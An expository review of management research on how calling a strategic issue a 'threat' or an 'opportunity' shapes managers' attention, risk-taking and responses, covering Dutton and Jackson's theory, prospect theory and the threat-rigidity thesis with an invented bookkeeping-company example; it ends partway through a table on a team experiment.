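# Threat and Opportunity Labels on Strategic Issues and How Managers Respond

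## What a strategic issue is and what the two labels mean

A strategic issue is a development inside or outside an organization that may affect its ability to reach its goals and whose meaning is still unsettled, such as a rival's new product or a proposed regulation. Before managers decide how to respond, they have to interpret the development, and they often do so by calling it a threat or an opportunity. Since the 1980s, management researchers have studied whether the choice of label changes what managers focus on, how much they spend, who makes the decision and how much risk they accept. The answer matters to anyone who writes for executives, because an executive often first learns of an issue from a document. The person or AI system that drafted it (the drafter) may have labeled the issue before the executive who must decide (the approver) reads about it.

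Teixeira, Serra and Miller (2023), in *Strategic Issues*, reviewed 77 articles going back to 1975 and found that the early definitions in strategic management soon converged. In the version they settle on, an issue is a development, trend or event that some decision-makers judge likely to have an important impact on the organization's objectives. Jane Dutton, the management scholar behind much of this literature, wrote with Susan Ashford in 1993 that "no issue is inherently strategic"; it becomes strategic when top management believes that it bears on performance. Teixeira and colleagues think the field has put too much emphasis on managers' judgment, since firms and even whole industries have failed to notice important developments in time. Both points can hold if we distinguish the development from the issue. A rival's price cut is a development whether or not anyone at head office has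 heard about it. It becomes an issue when managers put it on the agenda, and they choose how to label it.

### Why the facts rarely settle the reading

Strategic issues seldom arrive in a recognizable form. *Key Factors for Shortening Response Time in the Strategic Issues Diagnosis Process* (Potter, Minutolo and Lipinski, 2010) describes them as weak signals that reach the firm from various sources through many channels. Each issue also tends to be connected to others, and managers usually have too little data to formally calculate the best response. More data would not always help, because managers can agree on every figure and still disagree about what the figures mean for the firm.

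Often the same development really is both a threat and an opportunity. Human and Berthon (1990), in *From emergence to maintenance*, give the example of a change in how consumers live, which endangers an old product line and opens a market for new ones. They regard this as normal for strategic issues. They criticized SWOT analysis, a planning exercise that sorts a firm's situation into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, for encouraging "labelism". By this they meant that once managers have filed an issue under a heading, they attend to the heading and stop looking at the issue, which may have changed since. Human and Berthon argued this point from general considerations and did not test it. They surveyed chief executives at 119 companies on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, but asked about the importance and uncertainty of issues, not about labels.

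There is some evidence that how managers interpret an issue depends on the managers themselves. Kuvaas (1998), in *Strategic issue diagnosis*, studied 162 members of top management teams and found that how they made sense of trends and events varied with their own cognitive style, how their team processed information and how their organization scanned its surroundings. Earlier work by Thomas and others, which Teixeira and colleagues summarize, had found that individual characteristics played no significant role after allowing for the group and the organization. The two studies disagree about the individual, but both found that interpretations vary with something other than the issue itself.

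### How diagnosis became a subject of study

The first writers on strategic issues saw detecting them as the main difficulty. Annual planning was too slow for a turbulent market, so Ansoff (1980), in *Strategic issue management*, set out a system for spotting important trends early and responding to them quickly.

Dutton, Fahey and Narayanan (1983), in *Toward Understanding Strategic Issue Diagnosis*, shifted attention to what happens after someone has seen a strategic issue. They called diagnosis "a central but neglected process" in strategic decision making. They defined it as the process, covering both noticing and interpreting, by which decision-makers turn data and stimuli into a focused issue and then explore what the issue means.

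Their framework, which Potter and colleagues describe in full, has inputs, a process and outputs. The inputs are the participants' beliefs (their "cognitive maps"), their political interests, and the characteristics of the issue. The process is recursive, meaning that people redefine the same issue several times as new data and new participants arrive. It is also retroductive, meaning that people move back and forth between general assumptions and particular observations, and rely on past experience where they lack data. Finally, it is heterarchical, meaning that people from several parts of the organization take part, and each may try to steer the diagnosis in a preferred direction. The outputs are assumptions, an understanding of cause and effect, predictions, and "language and labels".

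Dutton and colleagues placed the label at the end of a diagnosis. In a large organization, though, the next person often starts from that label. A drafter works through the evidence, concludes that the issue is a threat and describes it that way to an approver, who may have seen none of the drafter's hesitation.

The 1983 paper was a theoretical essay and did not test whether labels have any effect. In 1987, Dutton and Susan Jackson went on to predict what managers would do under each label.

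### The three attributes of threat and opportunity

Dutton and Jackson also defined the two labels, and most later researchers started from their definitions, which are quoted in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006). A threat is a negative situation that will probably bring a loss and that the people facing it can do little to control. An opportunity is a positive situation that will probably bring a gain and that they can control to a reasonable degree. Each label therefore combines three attributes: positive or negative, gain or loss, and degree of control. According to George and colleagues, both labels also imply urgency and difficulty.

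The features that each label combines can occur separately. If a supplier raises its prices when three others are ready to take the order, a loss is likely but the firm has high control. A court ruling may bring a firm a windfall that it did nothing to cause and cannot speed up. When researchers measured how managers interpret events, they found two dimensions, resources gained or lost and control. George and colleagues report no support in those studies for a separate positive-negative dimension. The two dimensions correlated at between .50 and .56, so a manager's view of one explains only about 25 to 31 percent of the variation in the other. When a manager says "threat", a listener cannot be sure whether the worry is about losing resources or losing control, and the two worries may call for different responses.

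Jackson and Dutton found in 1988 that managers apply different rules to decide whether an issue is a threat and whether it is an opportunity, so the two labels are not opposite ends of one scale. The same issue can score high on both, which researchers call ambivalence. Ambivalence seems to be common in boardrooms. Bryce, Ashby and Ring (2024), in *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity*, describe directors making and revising their judgments to limit damaging threats such as fraud while exploiting opportunities such as acquisitions.

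It is less clear how often managers use these two words unprompted. Researchers use them often. Of the 66 papers in the review by Teixeira and colleagues that appeared after the 1987 article, 38 sorted issues into threats and opportunities, far more than used any other scheme. But in 1996, Gioia and Thomas found that top management teams in higher education sorted issues into "strategic" and "political" ones. In 1995, Smith examined 1,376 problem definitions that managers had given for situations facing organizations, and found "opportunity" in seven of them and "threat" in none. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that some published effects arise because researchers give participants a "pre-packaged" issue and ask them to classify it.

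This is a serious objection to the claim that managers naturally think in these two categories. It is a weaker objection to research on drafting, because an approver who opens a briefing paper receives an issue that someone else has already packaged and labeled. An experiment that supplies the label reproduces that situation quite well.

### One rival, two drafts

An invented example will serve from here on. A company sells bookkeeping software to small businesses, and a rival has just launched a cheaper service. The company's executive committee could receive this paper:

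> A rival has launched a bookkeeping service. This is a threat. The rival charges $30 a month and we charge $50. In the month of the launch, 200 of our 10,000 customers cancelled, up from 120 the month before. Enquiries from businesses new to bookkeeping software rose from 600 to 900. The rival offers no telephone support. We could release a cheaper version of our own in four months. The committee should choose a response by the end of April.

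Or it could receive this one:

> A rival has launched a bookkeeping service. This is an opportunity. The rival charges $30 a month, while we charge $50, and offers no telephone support. In the month of the launch, 200 of our 10,000 customers cancelled, up from 120 the month before. Enquiries from businesses new to bookkeeping software rose from 600 to 900. We could release a cheaper version of our own in four months. The committee should choose a response by the end of April.

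Only one word and the article before it differ, and neither word is false. The company lost 80 more customers than in the month before and heard from 300 more potential ones. If more than 80 of those 300 (a little over one in four) subscribe at the current price, the gain outweighs the extra cancellations. Nobody on the committee knows yet how many will subscribe or whether cancellations will level off. How much control the company has is equally debatable. It can respond with a cheaper version, but it has to wait four months and has no say over what the rival charges in the meantime.

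### Gains, losses and prospect theory

Much of the research on these labels borrows from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Its central idea is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than as final states of wealth. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university faculty hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds, at a time when a family's median net income was about 3,000 a month. One group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing; 84 percent took the sure gain. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing; 69 percent took the gamble. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for sure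 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, which has the same expected value. Only the starting point differed, and with it whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. This difference in description is called gain-loss framing. Part of the explanation for the results is that each additional unit of gain adds less value than the one before. For example, a gain of 800 feels worth more than 80 percent of a gain of 1,000, so people prefer a sure 800 to an 80 percent chance of 1,000 (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984). The same is true of losses. Losing 500 feels more than half as bad as losing 1,000, which makes an even chance of losing 1,000 more attractive than a sure loss of 500.

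Managers may not respond to a threat label by taking more risk, as they might to a loss, because loss is only one of the attributes the label implies. Low control is another, and it may reduce risk-taking, since the threat-rigidity thesis holds that people under threat fall back on familiar routines. Unlike the two gambles, the two drafts present the same figures in the same form, without restating a gain in one as a loss in the other. A study that rewrites the outcomes tests gain-loss framing, and its result may not carry over to a study that changes only one word.

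### The label effect and the event effect

A label effect is a change in the committee's response when only the word "threat" or "opportunity" changes. Giving one committee the threat draft and a comparable committee the opportunity draft would measure this effect. An event effect is a change in response when the facts become more threatening or more favorable, which could be measured by raising the cancellations from 200 to 600 and keeping the same label.

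Outside an experiment the two usually arrive together, since managers tend to say "threat" when things are worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one measures the response by the budget a committee approves:

| | Paper says "opportunity" | Paper says "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cancellations | $260,000 | $300,000 |
| 600 cancellations | $450,000 | $490,000 |

The label changes spending by $40,000, which is the difference between the cells in either row, and the event changes it by $190,000, the difference between the cells in either column. A researcher who surveyed real companies would probably find that those with 600 cancellations speak of a threat and those with 200 speak of an opportunity. The researcher would then see only the bottom right and top left cells, which are $230,000 apart, and could easily report that seeing an issue as a threat raises spending by that amount. In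 fact, the label accounts for $40,000 of the difference and the lost customers account for the other $190,000.

In experiments, researchers can also confuse the event effect with the effect of the label if they vary the wrong thing. Jackson and Dutton (1988), in *Discerning threats and opportunities*, varied the characteristics of an issue to show that these lead managers to perceive it as a threat or an opportunity. Their experiment is valuable evidence about how labels arise, but it is closer to measuring the event effect. It doesn't show what happens when a drafter changes the word and the characteristics stay the same.

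This is the quantity that matters to the drafter, who cannot lower the rival's price or bring back the 80 customers. If the approver would have reacted the same way to the figures alone, the drafter's choice of word had no effect, however large the event effect may be.

The standard theory of rational choice implies that the label should have no effect. It assumes that equivalent formulations of a choice produce the same preferences, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) call description invariance. They point to much evidence that people violate this assumption when the wording shifts between gains and losses. A label effect in a real committee would be harder to interpret, because the two drafts may not be fully equivalent to someone who knows the drafter. If the drafter has spent a month studying the market and writes "threat", the approver may sensibly take the word as a summary of things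 that did not fit on the page. That inference is sound to the extent that the drafter chose the label with care. If the drafter chose it out of habit, or to get a budget approved, the approver gives it the same weight but learns nothing about the rival.

A drafter who left out the rise in enquiries would probably also influence the committee, but by withholding a fact it needed. That effect would not show how much the word itself matters.

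## Dutton and Jackson on how issues get labeled and what follows

In *Categorizing Strategic Issues* (1987), Dutton and Jackson presented a theory of threat and opportunity labels that describes what happens between a manager's first look at an issue and the organization's response. They took the central idea from categorization theory, a psychological account of how people sort objects and events. According to this account, people usually compare what they see with a typical member of each category and choose the category with which it shares the most attributes, rather than check a strict definition.

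*Structuring Strategic Problems* (Gooding, 1989), a doctoral dissertation that tested parts of the theory on auto industry managers, illustrates the process with a swan. Someone who sees a white, long-necked bird swimming on a lake concludes that it is a swan. The observer cannot tell how large the bird's wings are while it is swimming, but assumes they are large because swans' wings usually are.

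Dutton and Jackson argued that managers sort strategic issues into categories such as "threat" and "opportunity". A manager who learns that a loss is likely, and that the firm can do little about it, labels the issue a threat. The manager then fills in missing details with assumptions that fit the label, and tends to interpret new information as confirming it. The organization therefore acts on a view of the issue that is partly assumed.

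In the invented case of the bookkeeping company, neither draft covers whether the rival can afford to keep charging $30 a month. A committee member who sees the launch as a threat will probably assume that it can, while one who sees an opportunity is more likely to assume that the price will have to rise. If cancellations fall from 200 to 150 the next month, the first may see a lull and the second a sign that the worst is over, although both have read the figure correctly.

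In the theory, managers do the matching themselves. An approver who accepts the label in a paper can skip that step and start filling in details. Gooding stresses that a frame exists in the decision-maker's mind, not in the text, so a writer can present a problem one way while the reader thinks of it another way. The approver may therefore not accept the label, and can still do the matching again by looking at the cancellations and enquiries.

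How much a reader fills in may also depend on how clearly the issue fits a category. According to research summarized by George and colleagues, when an event clearly fits one category, people are unlikely to consider others in drawing inferences about it, but when no category dominates, they may draw on several. A drafter therefore has the most room to change how readers interpret an ambiguous issue, but readers are also most likely to keep both the threat and the opportunity interpretations of such an issue in mind.

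Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa (2008), in *Toward an integrative cartography of two strategic issue diagnosis frameworks*, describe the threat–opportunity approach as an account of mainly automatic and emotional processes, and contrast it with an approach based on feasibility and urgency, which emphasizes deliberation. If they are right, Dutton and Jackson's 1987 theory should fit an executive skimming ten papers before a meeting better than a committee spending an afternoon on a single paper.

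### What each label should lead managers to do

Dutton and Jackson expected the label to affect who takes part in the response, how large it is and where the organization directs it:

| | Issue labeled a threat | Issue labeled an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Fewer people, mostly senior | More people, including lower levels |
| Scale of the response | Larger | Smaller |
| Where managers direct it | Inside the organization | At the organization's surroundings |

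The prediction about direction follows from the control each label implies. Managers who believe they cannot influence the source of a threat will change their own organization, which they do control. If they believe they are in control, as the word "opportunity" suggests, they are more likely to try to change the market around them.

At the bookkeeping company, executives who see the rival as a threat might meet in a small group and order deep cuts in the company's costs. Executives who see an opportunity might bring in sales and support staff and try a modest campaign aimed at the businesses that have started to enquire. A large response is not necessarily expensive, since deep cuts are a bigger change than a modest campaign but reduce spending.

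Dutton had already seen some of this pattern in the field. In *The Processing of Crisis and Non‐Crisis Strategic Issues*, Dutton (1986) traced several issues through a single organization and found preliminary support for the idea that decision-makers devote more resources to a crisis, centralize authority and produce more explanations of its causes. It is hard to tell how much the label contributed. In Gooding's summary, a crisis in that study was a critically important issue with time pressure and an uncertain outcome, so the crises probably differed from the other issues in their facts as well as their labels.

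Tjosvold's 1984 experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the wording. Gooding reports that Tjosvold gave managers case simulations that presented the situation as a crisis, a challenge or a minor issue. Managers who read about a crisis were less open to input from their subordinates than those who read about a challenge. "Crisis" and "challenge" are not quite the same as "threat" and "opportunity", but the result agrees with the prediction about who takes part.

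### How managers tell a threat from an opportunity

*Discerning threats and opportunities* tested the matching step in two studies, both of which Gooding describes. In the first, Jackson and Dutton asked general managers and strategic planners which attributes they associated with each label. The three attributes in the 1987 definitions best distinguished threats from opportunities.

The managers also associated some attributes, such as being a "major issue", with both labels. Other attributes, such as being "a crisis", were distinctive of one label and had no counterpart for the other. Jackson and Dutton therefore concluded that the labels are not opposite ends of one scale. The pattern also means that some alarming-sounding words may favor neither label. A drafter who calls the rival's launch a major issue tells the committee that it matters, but gives little hint about whether it is good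 or bad news.

The second study was an experiment with MBA alumni. Jackson and Dutton wrote eight scenarios, each about a different issue, and varied whether the attributes in them were distinctive or ambiguous. They measured how participants interpreted each issue. When a scenario contained attributes distinctive of a threat, participants reported the issue as a threat, as the theory predicts.

The strength of this effect varied between scenarios. Jackson and Dutton could not explain why, because they had not separated the content of the scenarios from the order in which participants read them. An issue might have produced a weaker effect because of its subject, or because participants were tired or had guessed the study's purpose by the time they reached it. Jackson and Dutton had used several issues expecting the effect to hold across all of them, but the experiment leaves that uncertain.

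Even so, the experiment supports the matching step. It did not test the later steps, in which the label is supposed to affect what managers assume and do.

### The threat bias

The results also suggested a threat bias, meaning that managers are more sensitive to characteristics they associate with threats than to those they associate with opportunities. Suppose, with invented numbers and a single scale for simplicity, that each sign of a threat moves a manager three points toward seeing a threat and each sign of an opportunity moves the manager two points the other way. A manager who saw two signs of each would lean two points toward seeing a threat, and would need a third sign of opportunity to return to neutral.

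If this holds for the bookkeeping company, the 80 extra cancellations will influence the committee more than equally important good news. The word "threat" may then change little, because many readers would have seen a threat in the cancellations anyway. The word "opportunity" could change their interpretation more, but it would have to outweigh the facts they notice most. Both points are inferences, since the experiment did not vary the label.

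*Information gathering and changes in threat and opportunity perceptions* (2007), a later field study, found a similar asymmetry. Managers kept records of how they gathered information about an ambiguous strategic issue. They came to see the issue as more of a threat the more time they spent searching, and as less of a threat the more diverse the information they found. Neither affected how much they saw it as an opportunity.

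This fits the idea that people judge threats and opportunities separately, and that information affects their judgments of threat more. It is less certain that longer searches cause managers to see more threat, since managers who are becoming worried may search for longer. If the results reflect cause and effect, a drafter who spends another week on the same kind of source may become gloomier without learning much, and would do better to look for different kinds of evidence.

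### What evokes a first reading

Gooding studied how managers interpret issues, what leads them to change their interpretations, and whether those interpretations affect the strategies they recommend. He studied 180 managers from 98 auto-supplier firms in the United States. A quarter were presidents or chief executives, and on average the managers had more than 15 years' experience in the industry. He examined threats and opportunities, which he located outside the firm, and strengths and weaknesses, which he located inside it. He left control out of his definitions, suggesting that control might reflect whether an issue lies outside or inside the firm.

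To choose his materials, he first had 52 managers at 16 suppliers rate how well various statements fitted their image of a problem caused outside or inside a firm. He then wrote a three-part scenario about Clark, a fictitious company in the hydraulic-line industry. In the threat version, export markets were closing, raw materials were getting more expensive, Clark was losing access to suppliers, and population shifts were reducing demand. The opportunity version reversed these statements. Other versions described Clark's management and workforce. "Equivocal" versions used statements that fitted causes both inside and outside the firm, such as competitors introducing more efficient production technologies.

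After each part, the managers rated the situation from −4 to +4 on several questions. Four of these made up the threat–opportunity scale: whether industry profit margins would fall or rise, whether industry sales would fall or rise, whether the industry was attractive, and whether Clark's environment presented threats or opportunities.

Whether the facts pointed to gains or losses accounted for 40 percent of the variation in the initial threat–opportunity ratings. When the facts clearly concerned the firm's surroundings, changing them from losses to gains raised the rating by about 3.7 points, according to the regression coefficients, compared with about 1.2 points in the equivocal versions.

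The managers' habits of attention, however, made no difference to how they read ambiguous facts. Before the scenario, Gooding had asked them to list factors likely to affect their own firms and to classify each as internal or external. He had expected those who listed mostly external factors to see threats or opportunities in Clark's situation, and the others to see strengths or weaknesses.

The manager interpreting the issue may still matter. Barreto and Patient (2013) studied managers within one firm who faced the same outside shock. Those who were further from where the shock occurred, and those who were more confident that the firm could deal with it, paid more attention to the opportunities it presented and less to the threats. Gooding had measured where managers look for causes, not whether they think their firm can cope.

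One of his own results also suggests this. Answers to the question about threats and opportunities correlated only weakly with the rest of the scale, between .33 and .34 after the first part of the scenario and between .15 and .25 after the second. They correlated somewhat more strongly, at .41 and .37, with answers about whether Clark had strengths or weaknesses. Perhaps the managers called a market an opportunity partly because they thought Clark could exploit it. If so, their answers partly reflected something close to the control attribute that Gooding had left out. The similar wording of the two questions could also explain the higher correlations.

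Answers to the same question suggest some caution about the threat bias. Although the design gave losses and gains equal weight, the average answer after the first part was 1.09 points on the opportunity side. A manager may react strongly to signs of threat while still expecting things to turn out well.

For the bookkeeping company, the main limitation of this study is that even the equivocal versions made clear whether Clark would gain or lose, and left unclear only where the gain or loss came from. None of the managers had to interpret a mixture like 80 lost customers and 300 new enquiries, where a label seems most likely to matter.

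### What leads managers to change a reading

In the second part of the scenario, 121 of the managers received facts that contradicted their first interpretation. People often hold on to their interpretations, so Gooding expected most of these managers to resist changing theirs. He predicted they would do so only if the original facts had been equivocal and the new ones concerned results, such as a fall in the industry's growth rate, rather than causes.

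Participants in Gooding's study readily changed their minds whatever kind of facts they had seen, and more readily if the original facts had been ambiguous. News about results influenced their judgments of threat and opportunity more than news about causes did, but it influenced their judgments of strength and weakness less. Gooding suspected that this reversal came from his materials, because he had struggled to find enough statements about results that clearly suggested a strength or weakness.

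This seems to count against the 1987 theory's claim that managers interpret new information as confirming the category they have chosen. But among the 46 managers whose contradictory facts concerned threats or opportunities, those who started out more optimistic tended to remain so, and the first rating accounted for 24 percent of the variation in the later one. The managers also had nothing at stake in their opinion of Clark. Gooding asked whether they would change their views as easily about their own firms, where an executive may have already defended a reading in public or built a budget on it.

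He distinguished this kind of change from reframing, in which a person gives old facts a new meaning. For example, a manager might first read ambiguous good news as a market opportunity and then receive facts that suggest a threat. The manager is reframing if they now see the earlier good news as evidence of Clark's own strengths.

Gooding concluded that some managers had done this, but his evidence was weak. The effect was statistically significant only when he controlled for the manager's other rating, and it then explained about 2 percent of the variation. It was no longer significant when he dropped the question about threats and opportunities from the scale. The study provides much better evidence that managers respond to new facts than that they reinterpret old ones.

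### From the reading to a recommendation

At the end of the scenario, the managers rated how desirable eleven corporate strategies would be for Clark. Gooding did not predict which strategies would go with each reading. Managers who saw a threat tended to favor temporarily scaling back operations, selling or closing part of the business, or liquidating it. Managers who saw an opportunity tended to favor concentration, which meant putting resources into selling the current product in the current market. The readings of threats, opportunities, strengths and weaknesses together accounted for 17 percent of the variation in support for scaling back and 9 percent for concentration.

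He then compared how well managers' interpretations of the situation and the facts in the last part of the scenario predicted their recommendations. Adding the facts to a prediction based on interpretations did not significantly improve it, but adding interpretations to a prediction based on the facts did. Managers who received the same facts but interpreted them differently tended to recommend different strategies.

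Of these studies, Gooding's came closest to testing the whole sequence in the 1987 theory, but it does not establish that the readings caused the recommendations. Gooding measured the readings but did not manipulate them, so a cautious temperament, for instance, could lead someone both to see threats and to favor closing plants. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the reading while keeping the facts the same.

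The recommendations are at least compatible with the prediction about direction, since scaling back and selling parts of a business change the organization itself. They are also drastic, which fits the prediction about scale, but they take resources out of the business. If a threat label did lead managers toward larger responses of this kind, the budget for dealing with the issue could fall.

Evidence from a real event fits the theory less well. Gooding recounts a 1982 article in which Meyer studied how hospitals dealt with a doctors' strike. One administrator who saw the strike as a crisis decided to wait it out, and the hospital suffered heavy financial losses. Another saw it as a "good experiment" and quickly adapted the hospital's internal operations, and the hospital made a profit. The more favorable reading went with the larger change, and with a change inside the organization. Dutton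 and Jackson predicted the opposite on both counts. Two hospitals cannot settle the matter, particularly since the one that adapted may have been better able to do so. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, a later survey of executives, reports the expected effects for threats but not for opportunities.

Neither the 1988 studies nor Gooding's examined who takes part in a decision. Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner later took up the 1987 prediction about participation in *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, describing it as still lacking empirical support. Apart from Tjosvold's, the nearest earlier test was Fredrickson's 1985 experiment, which Gooding also describes. Fredrickson gave MBA students a business case that described the situation as either a "problem" or an "opportunity". Students who read about a problem produced more comprehensive plans and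 encouraged outsiders to take part. If "problem" resembles "threat", this is the reverse of the 1987 prediction.

Fredrickson then repeated the experiment with upper-middle-level executives. A check confirmed that they had noticed whether the case presented a problem or an opportunity, but their recommendations did not differ significantly between the two labels. Gooding thought Fredrickson might have measured the wrong actions, because gain-loss framing influences experts as well as novices. However, that finding may not carry over to labels.

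## The threat-rigidity thesis of Staw, Sandelands and Dutton

Some of Dutton and Jackson's predictions about threats go back to a paper Dutton wrote six years earlier with Barry Staw and Lance Sandelands. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that individuals, groups and organizations tend to behave rigidly in threatening situations. This threat-rigidity thesis concerns danger itself, not the word "threat". Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the thesis to a company that was cutting its workforce, give its definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive impending harm to their "vital interests". Dutton and Jackson's 1987 definition is broader because it does not require that anything vital be at stake.

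### How threat leads to the familiar response

Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, describes the same sequence in individuals, groups and organizations. Threat restricts information processing, so attention narrows and information arrives through fewer channels. Threat also constricts control, meaning that fewer people, higher in the hierarchy, make the decisions. Both changes push individuals, groups and organizations toward the responses they have learned best.

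An individual under threat notices less and relies more on existing beliefs. In a group, members press for agreement, ignore unusual solutions and leave the decision to whoever is dominant. In an organization, communication channels overload, so managers fall back on what they already know and exchange simpler messages. Senior managers take over decisions, make procedures more formal and cut costs.

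Control can also move upward because people lower down give it up. Foushee and Helmreich noted in 1988 that junior members of a flight crew are more hesitant to question the captain in an emergency and sometimes fail to pass on information the captain needs.

*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) illustrates both kinds of narrowing with an ambush in Iraq. The officers commanding a company mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run attack. They made conflicting reports fit that first belief and ordered a reaction force to drive straight into the ambush. They also turned down valuable help from their battalion, which Kamphuis attributes to a drive to stay in control.

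At the bookkeeping company, the chief executive and the head of finance might decide on a response alone. They might look only at the cancellations, never discuss the 300 additional enquiries, and repeat the cost cuts that got the company through its last bad year. Such cuts would also fit the 1987 prediction that managers take larger-scale action in response to threats, since a familiar response can also be drastic.

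### The evidence behind the thesis

Staw and colleagues built their argument from three existing bodies of research and did not collect new data. For individuals, they relied on stress experiments, largely from the 1940s and 1950s. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, traces early work in this field to reports from the Second World War that pilots who were skilled in peacetime often made critical mental errors and crashed in combat. For groups, Staw and colleagues used research on cohesion and conformity, and for organizations they used studies of crisis and retrenchment.

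Staw and colleagues acknowledged that the meanings of "threat" and "control" only overlapped across these literatures, and that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. An anxious person who overlooks a detail and a company that stops consulting its sales staff have both restricted information, but not necessarily for the same reason. Psych Safety therefore treats the parallel between the three levels as well argued but not yet demonstrated.

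### When a group splits

Staw and colleagues predicted that members of a threatened group become more cohesive, support their leaders and press one another to agree if they blame the threat on something outside the group and believe they can prevail. If members blame the group's own failings, or do not expect to win, Staw and colleagues predicted that cohesion falls, members dissent, the leaders' position weakens and control loosens. Later writers often leave out these conditions.

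The bookkeeping company's executives may rally behind the chief executive if they think they are losing customers to a rival's low prices, but the committee may split if they think customers are leaving because the head of product ignored years of requests for a cheaper version.

This condition is in tension with Dutton and Jackson's later definition, in which low control is part of what makes an issue a threat. A group that believes it has little control may also doubt that it can win, and then the 1981 paper predicts looser control, not tighter. The two can be reconciled by distinguishing control over the source of a threat from confidence about surviving it. The bookkeeping company cannot make its rival raise prices, but its executives may still expect to do well. A researcher who asks only whether managers see a "threat" will not learn which of these beliefs they hold.

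Staw and colleagues also used their thesis to question groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's idea that cohesive groups make poor decisions because their members value agreement too highly. Every case Janis used to develop the idea involved an external threat, so threat, rather than cohesion, may have started the process. They cited an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not worsen their decisions, contrary to what Janis expected. In 1992, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues varied cohesion and threat separately. They used group labels to make groups more cohesive and threatened members' self-esteem, and they produced the poor decisions associated with groupthink. Cohesion and threat each affected some of the symptoms that members reported, but neither strengthened the effect of the other. This suggests that threat matters in its own right, though it does not make cohesion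 irrelevant.

More recent work on teams also suggests that the effects of threat can depend on the group. *Tug-of-War*, a dissertation on power struggles, proposes that members who feel threatened may seek power to protect themselves, especially if the team's structure encourages each of them to cope alone. In *Fuse or Fracture?*, Spoelma and Ellis ran two experiments with 184 teams that had internal divisions. They expected threat to worsen decisions in teams divided by the information their members held, because members would fight over status, and they found partial support for this. Threat had a different effect in teams divided by identity, and Spoelma and Ellis reject the idea that threat is always bad for teams.

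### When the familiar response works

Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could be appropriate when the environment changes incrementally, because a response that worked before may still be right. If the environment changes radically, what people learned earlier no longer applies, and repeating old responses makes the threat worse. Martins's doctoral dissertation, *Threat Rigidity* (2017), reproduces the original model's feedback loop, in which a rigid response either reduces the threat or intensifies it, and an intensified threat leads to more rigidity.

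Suppose the bookkeeping company survived an earlier price war by offering a discount. If the new rival is another firm selling a similar product for less, the discount will probably work again, and the executives will save weeks of discussion. But if the rival has found a much cheaper way of keeping books, the discount would reduce revenue without stopping the cancellations, and the executives, now more worried, might centralize further and offer a larger discount. Staw and colleagues called the effect two-edged because it can increase either an organization's chance of surviving or its chance of failing.

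Many later writers dropped this point. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing for Resilience*, remark that "threat-rigidity" has become a pejorative term, although Staw and colleagues thought the effect could be functional. Martins, for example, calls the usual reactions "entirely counterproductive" because a crisis necessarily differs from earlier threats. This argument holds for radical change but ignores incremental change. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, keeps the distinction by noting that learned responses are sometimes effective, but are often maladaptive against a large, new and unforeseen threat.

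Executives usually have to choose a response before they know which kind of change they face. Narrowing the information they consider is especially harmful at that point, because they lose evidence they need to judge whether their old response still fits. Even executives who plan to repeat the discount would benefit from first asking how the rival can afford to charge $30.

### How later researchers used the thesis

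In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on the thesis. They concluded that this research has not been faithful to the theory's assumptions and core arguments, and that researchers have done little to develop the theory. They ask for clearer accounts of which threats produce rigid responses, more research on the conditions under which this happens, and better methods for following rigidity across levels and over time. Such methods matter because the thesis links a manager's thinking to what a company does months later, and a study of only one cannot show that link.

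Martins had reached a similar judgment eight years earlier, describing attempts to test the thesis as few and their results as mixed. The thesis is about a cognitive mechanism, but according to Martins, researchers have generally measured behavior, which may be only loosely connected to it. A firm-level study by Asija and Ringov, *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, illustrates the difficulty. It used a quasi-natural experiment, which relies on an outside event instead of random assignment, and found that the threat of losing knowledge can make firms' research and development less dynamic. The firms' behavior would look much the same whether managers stopped considering alternatives, as the thesis predicts, or considered every alternative and decided there was less point in starting projects whose results they might lose.

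Martins tried to measure the mechanism more directly by surveying foreign-trade companies. Rigidity was related to market orientation, roughly how closely a company attends to its customers and competitors. However, the survey relied on respondents' own accounts, and a statistical model of such answers is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment.

Martins points out that the 1981 paper used "rigidity" to mean both continuing with what one is doing and going back to what one did before. The bookkeeping company would be rigid in the first sense if it kept its price at $50, and in the second if it returned to the discounts of the last price war. A researcher who accepts either as confirmation will find rigidity almost everywhere. Later research on newspapers complicates the definition further by showing that a company can be rigid in one respect and flexible in another.

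Companies without a familiar response may behave differently. Martins describes a 2012 study by Muurlink and others of five young, small-to-medium-sized companies, which had no earlier successes to repeat and were more flexible in a crisis. Five cases are too few to establish this, but we would expect it if threat makes people fall back on habits.

George and colleagues have tried to combine the thesis with prospect theory, whose account of losses seems to point the other way.

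### Experiments on people under threat

Kamphuis ran one of the more direct tests of the thesis. Three-person teams of civilians had to plan the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, one handled logistics and the third led the team, and each received different messages about roads, weather and rebel activity. Kamphuis told 13 of the 26 teams that the study concerned performance at high altitude. These teams worked in a climatic chamber and believed the oxygen might fall to the level found at 6,000 meters, although the air was never changed. A physician warned them about headaches, heart palpitations, vomiting and fainting.

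The effect sizes below are the differences between the average threatened team and the average team in the other group, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Teams under threat | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant "hidden" messages opened | Fewer | 0.72 |
| Members' sense of overview | Lower | 1.03 |
| Leader's control | Higher | 1.17 |
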